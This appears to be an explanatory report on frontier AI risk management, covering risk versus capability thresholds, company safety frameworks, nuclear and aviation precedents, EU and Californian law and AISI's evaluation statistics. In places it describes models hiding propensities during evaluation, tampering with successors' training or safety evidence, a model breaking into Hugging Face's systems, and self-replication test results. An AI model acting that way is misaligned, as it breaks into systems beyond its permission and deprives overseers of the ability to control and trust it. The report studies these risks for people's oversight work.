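# Measuring and managing the risks of frontier AI models, and the case for national AI safety institutes

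## What risk means and how AI developers assess it now

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A model that can fix a bank's software can often also find flaws that a thief could exploit, and one that can explain virology to students may be able to help someone make a biological weapon. Frontier AI risk management means assessing how much harm these models could cause, deciding how much is acceptable, and reducing the rest. The companies that build the models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, do most of this work.

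Governments also do some of this assessment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models and studies the dangers they pose. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works with developers on tests and standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

The vocabulary of risk comes from older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order of work in these industries: settle the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk, identify what could go wrong, estimate its likelihood and consequences, compare the result with the criteria, and reduce the risk until it meets them. They find that AI developers' practices often fit this order badly, and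 that standards bodies wrote most existing AI standards for systems that do one job.

### From hazard to risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm. With AI, the hazard is usually a capability, something the model can do, such as finding flaws in software. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a rule about who may use the model. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so identifying a capability is not enough to determine the risk.

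A frontier model's score on a set of hacking problems measures a hazard, but nobody can work out from it how much harm the model will cause. A lock-picking exam has the same limit. If a student opens nineteen of twenty front-door locks, each in under a minute, the exam has measured the hazard well, but the result can't be used to predict how many houses in the town will be burgled next year. Every working locksmith would get the same mark, so it doesn't show whether the student wants to burgle anyone. The number of burglaries also depends on how many others have the same skill, how often they go out at night, which houses have alarms and what the owners keep in them.

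In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick defined risk through three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers form a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and damage, and the risk is the whole list.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn the questions into arithmetic. For each scenario they multiply three numbers:

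risk = frequency × probability × harm

Frequency is how often per year something starts the chain of events, probability is the chance that the chain then runs to its end, and harm is the damage if it does. For attacks by people, Murray and colleagues split frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. Multiplying frequency, probability and harm gives the average harm per year. That average is the same for a town that loses $1,000 every day and a town that loses $365 million once in a thousand years (invented figures), though any insurer would treat these towns differently. Partly for that reason, Murray and colleagues estimate the distribution of outcomes as well as the average.

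### Total risk and added risk

Suppose now that a publisher brings out an excellent lock-picking guide. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per burglary | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 200 | 30% | $2,000 | $120,000 |
| Guide on open sale | 220 | 40% | $2,000 | $176,000 |
| Guide on sale to licensed locksmiths, with some leaks | 210 | 35% | $2,000 | $147,000 |

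Before the guide, the town has 50 burglars who make four attempts each and succeed three times in ten, and the total risk is $120,000 a year. Open sale of the guide brings in five more burglars and raises the success rate to four in ten, which increases the total risk to $176,000. The $56,000 difference is the added risk, which much of the literature calls "marginal risk". The improvement in a burglar's success rate is the uplift. Restricting sales is a safeguard, and it cuts the added risk to $27,000. The total risk that remains with safeguards in place, here $147,000, is the residual risk. A reader of the guide might open 95% of locks on a workbench and still fail at six houses in ten, because neighbours can notice a break-in.

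An estimate of the risk a model adds depends on the baseline, meaning what people could do without the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares the help a model gives a novice who wants a biological or chemical weapon with the help available from the tools of 2021. For novel weapons of the same kinds, the baseline in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for a baseline that changes over time, since the risk added by Google's own release is probably low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

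That reasoning works for a single release but can mislead when applied to many. If ten publishers sell guides of equal quality, each can truthfully say that its own adds almost nothing to the other nine, even though burglaries have gone up. Anthropic uses "marginal risk" in this sense, comparing its models with other developers' systems, and has attached conditions to the argument. It has committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms. If the comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve. A baseline fixed at 2021 does not shift with each new release, but the conditions of that year become harder to reconstruct every year.

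### Harm that nobody asked for

In misuse, a person wants to cause harm and the model helps. Developers also worry that a model could take harmful actions that no one told it to take. The underlying fault is usually called misalignment, and the extreme outcome is called loss of control, which OpenAI describes as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where staff rely heavily on models and give them access to sensitive systems. A model there could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe.

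Subtracting the risk that exists without AI doesn't help here, because without AI there are no such events. The added risk is therefore the total risk, and there are no past records from which to estimate a starting rate. Frequency now depends on how often a model tends to begin a harmful course of action when given the chance, which researchers call its propensity, rather than on the number of attackers. Google makes much the same distinction. For misuse, its reviewers consider what other public models can do and how often related incidents have happened. For misalignment, and for models that automate AI research, they consider propensities and don't compare the model with others.

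Propensities are hard to test because a model that knows it is being evaluated may hide them. Even OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluations (structured tests of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards).

### From the Seoul commitments to today's frameworks

Anthropic published the first company framework for these risks in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit, where the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Chinese and Emirati ones. Each promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models and to state when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", according to the UK Government's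 *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below that limit.

The promises are voluntary, and companies' record of keeping them is mixed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twenty signatories by December 2025 and twelve published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without a published framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM has summarised its existing practice instead, and Samsung has published a framework for AI on devices.

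The twelve documents have a good deal in common. METR sorted their contents into nine elements:

| Element | What the company undertakes | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name abilities that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protect the trained parameters from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limit access and block dangerous uses | 12 |
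| Halting deployment | Hold back a model if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Halting development | Stop building it on the same ground | 8 |
| Capability elicitation | Draw out the model's best performance in tests | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | Fix when and how often to test | 9 |
| Accountability | Arrange internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | Revise the policy periodically | 12 |

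The count measures presence, not quality. Even so, the count of seven for elicitation is a weakness, because a test that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities can wrongly place a dangerous model below its threshold.

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of how its product could lead to catastrophe. From this it derives a capability threshold, a limit defined by what the model can do. Anthropic, for example, sets a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

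The developer then tests the new model. It can start with a simple check of whether the model scores below an older one that it has already judged safe enough. If the result is inconclusive, it can look for a skill that experts think novices lack, such as laboratory technique, and that the model might supply. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such a skill a bottleneck. The most direct test is a simulation in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a large part of the task, with and without the model, and the testers compare their success rates.

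If the model has reached the threshold, the developer applies safeguards. OpenAI has also applied them when it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical misuse include classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and defences against theft of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model at the "High" threshold. At "Critical", the safeguards must already work during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The people who decide whether the risk is acceptable therefore work for the company that wants to sell the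 model, or sit on its board.

The leading frameworks changed considerably in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February and now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that a developer who pauses alone may leave the field to rivals with weaker protections. It also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, which analyse the absolute risk left after safeguards. GovAI thinks the reports are valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also fears that other companies will use the policy rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

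OpenAI acted under more pressure. In August the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. It had concluded that Astra, a forthcoming system, might have reached a critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

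In September, the company went further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The paper's ideal is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had laid out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The older frameworks concentrated on release, which is too late to prevent the damage from a model that breaks out during testing.

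### What a capability threshold leaves out

The Seoul signatories promised to keep risks below a limit, but most of them set limits on capability instead. Murray and colleagues object that capability is only the source of risk, and that capability thresholds often leave out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm occurs. In terms of the formula, a capability threshold mostly concerns the probability that an attempt succeeds. It doesn't cover who would misuse the model, how often, or how much damage would result.

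Capability thresholds can miss differences in risk. Suppose two models have identical scores on every hacking test, but one is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, while the other is available only to a few vetted security firms. Both fall on the same side of any capability threshold, yet hardly anyone would call their risks equal. Thresholds can also miss the danger of several abilities that look tolerable individually but may together make an attack workable.

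METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examines Anthropic's account of automated research and development, meaning AI that speeds up the building of better AI. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. This doesn't necessarily mean the threshold is faulty, since an early warning should come before the danger, but it does mean that crossing the threshold can't be used to measure the danger.

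Developers are aware of the gap between capability and risk. OpenAI counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident as severe harm, and says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But its published tiers mainly describe what a model can do.

Developers have a decent reason to assess capability rather than estimate risk, since they can test a model before release but cannot observe how criminals will later use it. Murray and colleagues concede that data on harm traceable to AI are scarce, which makes any estimate of frequency or damage hard to check. But capability is also getting harder to assess. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required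 more subjective assessments than it would like. If capability assessments also depend on opinion, the main practical reason for preferring them to risk estimates gets weaker.

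## Deciding how much risk is too much

Once a company has spent months building a model and has seen the test results, it has a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable. Other dangerous industries guard against this by setting a limit in advance. A limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm is called a risk threshold. AI developers have mostly set capability thresholds instead, and they can't know whether these keep the risk low enough until they decide how low it needs to be.

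### The nuclear and aviation precedents

In the early decades of nuclear power, American regulators had no accident probabilities to work with. They relied on cautious design, a fixed list of accidents that a plant had to withstand, and several layers of defence, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission set out to calculate the chance of an accident. The final version of its Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400, came out in October 1975.

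The analysts drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and branch wherever a safety system may work or fail. They also drew fault trees, which trace a failed system back to the parts that could have caused the failure. With a failure rate for each part, they could calculate a probability for the whole accident. According to the press release, a person living near a plant had one chance in five billion a year of dying in a reactor accident.

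Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings, especially about the study's executive summary, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group admired the method and could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study greatly understated their margins of error. Data were scarce, and nobody could quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

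In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the commission's response. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply based on reviews by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, concludes that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most, and had more likely overstated it. Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. WASH-1400 had identified key weaknesses behind the accident, and the American Nuclear Society credits this with restoring the study's reputation. The accident was good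 evidence for the study's list of scenarios, but a single accident can't confirm a figure like one in five billion.

US regulators later adopted a numerical benchmark that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A hundred reactors that just met it would average one such accident a century. The benchmark doesn't measure deaths, and core damage can occur without killing anyone, as it did at Three Mile Island. The NRC now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgment.

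British nuclear regulators set limits directly on the risk of death. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that they consider the risk to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the usual British rule requires an operator to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

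In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so engineers calculate the chance from the failure rates of parts rather than observing it directly. Many of these parts have long service records, which remain useful because the design changes little from year to year.

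AI developers have few recorded incidents to learn from, new models appear every few months, and researchers poorly understand why models fail. Attackers also deliberately look for ways around safeguards. Nuclear regulators are a relatively close precedent because they too began with little data. They got into trouble when they presented a rough estimate as a precise one.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

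In a GovAI paper, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. They set the capability threshold at that level and specify the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. The developer still bases everyday decisions mainly on capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates.

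Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. All the figures in this example are invented. Because the limit fixes the severity, only frequency and probability remain to be worked out. If analysts expect 0.5 attempts a year, or one every two years, and the model doesn't change that number, then:

0.5 × increase in the chance of success ≤ 0.0001

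The chance of success per attempt may therefore rise by at most 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000.

To apply a limit on the overall chance of a successful attack, analysts have to break the attack into steps. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting the materials, then a 10% chance of making the weapon, then a 50% chance of releasing it as planned, the overall chance of success is 1%. If the limit is 1.02% and the model helps only with making the weapon, it can raise the chance at that step from 10% to no more than 10.2% (20% × 10.2% × 50% = 1.02%). The capability threshold would have to be so low that almost any real help with that step would reach it.

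| Situation (invented figures) | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successful attacks a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5 | 1.00% | 0.0050 | – |
| Model exactly at the limit | 0.5 | 1.02% | 0.0051 | 0.0001 |
| Capable model without safeguards | 0.5 | 1.40% | 0.0070 | 0.0020 |
| Model that gives no real help but encourages attempts | 0.6 | 1.00% | 0.0060 | 0.0010 |

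The capable model raises the chance of making the weapon to 14% and exceeds the limit twentyfold, so its developer could release it only with safeguards that removed 95% of the added risk. The model in the last row gives attackers nothing useful and would pass any capability test, but it still exceeds the limit tenfold because more people try to make the weapon.

The example also explains why Koessler and colleagues don't want decisions to rest on risk thresholds alone. Testers would need about 350,000 people in each group to distinguish a success rate of 10.2% from one of 10% by the usual statistical standards. Analysts would have to rely on judgment instead, and a modest error in estimating the number of attempts could outweigh everything the testers had measured. For now, Koessler and colleagues would let a breach of the threshold trigger further steps, such as extra tests or a report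 to the board or the regulator, who might have a veto.

A threshold must also specify the period, dangers and developers it covers. A limit on harm within twelve months fits a company's budget year but leaves out harm from a weapon that takes three years to build. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. AI would need a similar decision about whether developers share one limit. If ten companies each add a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the public faces an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year.

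The risk limit for frontier AI can't simply come from another industry. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another, and many have settled on a 1 in a million chance per year of an individual's death, but they disagree widely about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances set the unacceptable level at 1 in 10,000 a year, while Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels set it at 1 in a billion.

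Part of the disagreement is about how much worse a large accident is than several small ones. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for a hundred deaths and 1 in a billion for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted likelihood a hundredfold, so the rule treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total toll. Catastrophic AI risks are mostly large and rare, so a regulator who adopted the Dutch rule would set much stricter limits than one who looked only at average deaths.

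### What European and American law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including those from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta did not. The developer xAI signed only the safety chapter.

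For each of the main risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The signatory may also include risk estimates in the definitions. It must leave a safety margin to allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities, for later improvements and for safeguards that people get around. It may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

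The Code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words rather than numbers. Its examples include a score of "moderate" and a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact, as well as percentages and sums in euros. Each company can also choose how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company must at least choose in advance, which stops it from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. The company must then send the AI Office, the European Commission's body for these models, a report that justifies its decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

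The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

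The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security and independent testing. If the answers fall short, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

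California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework and follow it.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer may use several tiers and may express the thresholds in words. They do not have to be "measurable", a word that does not appear in the statute (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

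The statute is more exact about harm. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models). A developer therefore can't excuse a model for giving dangerous information by arguing that it adds little to what other models already offer.

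A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Although this is a small sum for such a company, it gives developers a reason to avoid precise limits, since the state can prove the breach of a numerical limit more easily than the breach of a qualitative one.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that bring it close to California's law. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. Developers who sell across the United States will have to comply with all three.

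### How outside raters judge the companies' limits

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scores company frameworks against weighted criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's framework scored 16% for setting a risk tolerance. Whether the company has defined a risk tolerance at all made up 80% of the weight, and OpenAI scored 20% on that criterion. It earned partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It lost marks because it had not tied its capability thresholds to that definition.

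To do better, a company would have to state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. SaferAI wants companies to keep this limit separate from key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that give indirect evidence about a risk. OpenAI's newer definition of severe harm is much stricter and closely matches the figures in California's law, but it still covers only severity.

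The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert judgment rather than fixed weights. For the summer edition, seven reviewers received evidence on nine companies and each graded the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received B−, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C− and xAI D. The four companies without a published framework did worse, with D− for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The index finds that thresholds are "rarely quantitative" and recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

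The two ratings are not independent, because the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Both organisations also want stricter rules. SaferAI helped organise a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers early and actively. The institute marks companies on whether they have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the institute's reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which the California Legislature lists among the sponsors of SB 53.

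These positions may well affect a choice between C+ and B−. They matter less for the finding about numbers, because anyone can check whether a framework states a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a research workshop, also describes existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability.

### False precision, and who sets the number

Critics of numerical limits can point to WASH-1400. Its reassuring figures stood for more than three years before the NRC disowned them, and AI risk analysts have even less data than nuclear analysts had then. A company that must keep its estimated risk below 1 in 10,000 can also look for assumptions that produce 1 in 20,000. Koessler and colleagues accept that thresholds create this temptation, and that a number can make an estimate seem more plausible than it is. They suggest using outside assessors and having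 different people estimate different steps of an attack, so that no one person controls the result.

The NRC's 1979 instructions still let staff use rough estimates to compare two designs, because an error that affects both estimates equally does not change which design appears safer. But checking an AI model against a fixed limit requires an absolute estimate, and an error of the same size can reverse that decision.

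A worse problem with vague limits is that no evidence can show that a company has broken them. If a framework rules out "significant" help to attackers, two people can read the same test results and disagree, and the company's own reading will usually prevail. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will take.

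An exact limit on risk can be useful even when estimates of the risk are uncertain. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and analysts put a model's added risk somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 (invented figures). They are unsure by a factor of ten, yet the whole range lies above the limit. If their range ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the evidence would not show whether the risk exceeded the limit, and a rule agreed in advance could require more safeguards until it did. False precision comes from reporting a single figure and hiding the range, as the summary of WASH-1400 in effect did. That is a reason to publish the uncertainty, but it is not an argument against having a limit.

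Whoever sets the limit decides how much danger other people must live with. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have a better claim to set it than developers do, because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. Developers know more about their models, but governments know more about likely attackers and society's weak points, so neither can produce a good number alone. Whoever sets the limit must also decide what benefits would justify the risk. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of, say, a new medicine.

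A frontier model could cause harm in any country, including many with no say over the company that built it, so even an elected government would be setting the limit partly for people in other countries. Governments have so far mostly avoided setting one. The EU lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, within a process that officials can inspect. California's legislators set a threshold for how severe the harm must be, but for likelihood they required only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

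## Measuring what a model can do, with its margin of error

A limit on capability is useful only if someone can find out whether a model has reached it. Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a real weapon with a model's help, so they use harmless or simulated tasks. A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and the tasks are only a sample of those an attacker would face. The result of an evaluation is therefore an estimate, and anyone who relies on it needs to know how far off it could be.

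### From the task to the score

Testers begin by choosing tasks that resemble steps in a threat model. The simplest tasks are questions, and AISI has more than 280 open-ended ones each on biology and chemistry. PhD-level experts score 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025.

An agent task gives the model tools and a goal to reach on its own. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, it must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range combines many such steps into one long attack on a simulated network. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to be tested either with or without AI.

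| Type of evaluation | Cost | Realism | Speed of ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Low; a program or another model marks the answers | Low; it tests knowledge, not execution | Fast; models overtook PhD-level biologists on AISI's questions in early 2024 |
| Agent task | Up to hundreds of dollars per task | Moderate; each task tests one skill in isolation | Fast; models went from failing every expert-level hacking task to passing most of them in about a year |
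| Cyber range | High; one attempt can use 100 million tokens | Higher; the model must complete a whole attack, but nobody defends the network | Fast so far; a model had solved both of AISI's ranges by May 2026 |
| Uplift trial | Highest; it takes a laboratory, staff and weeks of volunteers' time | Highest; people do the physical work | The design lasts, but the result applies only to the models in the trial |

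Next, testers choose the model's scaffold and token budget. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, such as a command line, and returns the results. The budget limits how many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, the model may use. A poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak. AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold by changing its instructions, its command-line tool and the way it handled long tasks. The model's success rate at hacking rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before.

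This is called capability elicitation. AISI published a structured protocol for such experiments on its *Science of Evaluations* page in July 2025, to help calibrate risk assessments. In the hacking experiment, its engineers tuned the scaffold on a separate set of development tasks. Tuning it on the test itself might have produced tricks that work only on that test.

The testers then run each task several times, because a model's output is partly random. The Trends Report usually used ten attempts per task.

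Grading is easy when a program can check whether the model retrieved the right text. Open-ended answers need judgment, and testers often use another model to grade them. AISI points out that these automated graders tend to give higher marks to models of their own family, and some also to long answers or a particular style. To take an invented example, if a grader put one model five points ahead of another, but human experts marking the same answers found no difference, the lead would come from the grader. AISI addresses this by fitting a single statistical model to all the scores, which assesses the grader's reliability and compares the tested models at the same time. For AI-written laboratory protocols, it also checked more directly by trying a selection of them in a real laboratory.

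### Twelve successes in forty attempts

Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts at a hacking test, a success rate of 30%. All the figures in this example are invented. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small samples, gives the range of true success rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.3, n is the 40 attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 18% to 45%.

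That calculation treats the 40 attempts as independent. But suppose the testers made 10 attempts at each of four tasks, and the model succeeded 8, 3, 1 and 0 times. Attempts at the same task clearly tend to turn out alike. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always turn out the same. Here it is about 0.5. With m attempts per task and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of attempts is:

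n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 7

The 40 attempts carry only as much information as about seven independent ones, which widens the interval to roughly 9% to 65%. To measure how good a model is at hacking in general, testers need more tasks rather than more attempts at the same four. Even a thousand attempts at each of the four would be equivalent to only eight independent attempts, while one attempt at each of 40 different tasks would be equivalent to 40.

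The Trends Report allows for this by calculating a success rate for each task and treating that rate as a single observation. In the example, this gives a standard error of 18 percentage points, compared with 7 if the testers wrongly count all 40 attempts as independent.

Small sets of tasks can also make rankings meaningless. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria (95% interval 34–48%) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% (33–49%), which is too close for the test to rank them. Both scored clearly higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose interval is 13–24%.

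*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's method for more complicated data, a hierarchical Bayesian framework. "Hierarchical" means it treats attempts as parts of tasks, and tasks as parts of wider subjects, and estimates all the levels together. "Bayesian" means it starts with a range of plausible values for each quantity and narrows the range as data come in.

If we simplify the four-task example by treating the average of 30% and the correlation of 0.5 as already known, the task with 8 successes in 10 attempts gets an estimated success rate of about 75%, and the task with no successes in 10 gets about 3%. The second estimate is above zero because ten failures don't prove that the model can never succeed. A fifth task with two failures in two attempts would get 10%, which is closer to the average because the task has less data of its own.

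AISI's post on the method, *HiBayES*, reports that simple averages can lead testers to overestimate or underestimate a model, especially when some subjects have many more questions than others. In a trial on GAIA, a public set of agent tasks, HiBayES handled tasks that models either always or never solved. The trial also showed that more reasoning effort helped some models and not others. Borrowing information across tasks works only if the tasks are reasonably alike. If one task needs a skill that the others don't, a model's success on the others is weak evidence of how well it will do on that task, and the estimate for that task could be too high.

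A model that fails every test may still be able to do the task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 40 failures in 40 attempts, the true rate could still be around 7%. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 2 times in 10,000, testers would need about 15,000 independent attempts with no successes. At a hypothetical $200 an attempt, this would cost $3 million for one kind of task and one model.

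Testers can at least avoid wasting attempts on questions they have already settled. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that monitors results as they arrive and stops testing a task or group of tasks when the range of plausible success rates is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop requires more data before stopping, because a rare success may be what the testers are looking for.

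In AISI's trials, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without changing the scores. The savings were that large because the trials planned many runs. *Knowing When to Stop*, the accompanying paper, describes 10 attempts at each of 200 items from public benchmarks. A cyber range test with 10 planned attempts leaves far fewer runs to cut.

### AISI's capability results

By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. The Trends Report combines the results without naming the models:

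| Test | Earlier models | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone with 1–3 years' experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards copying themselves to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
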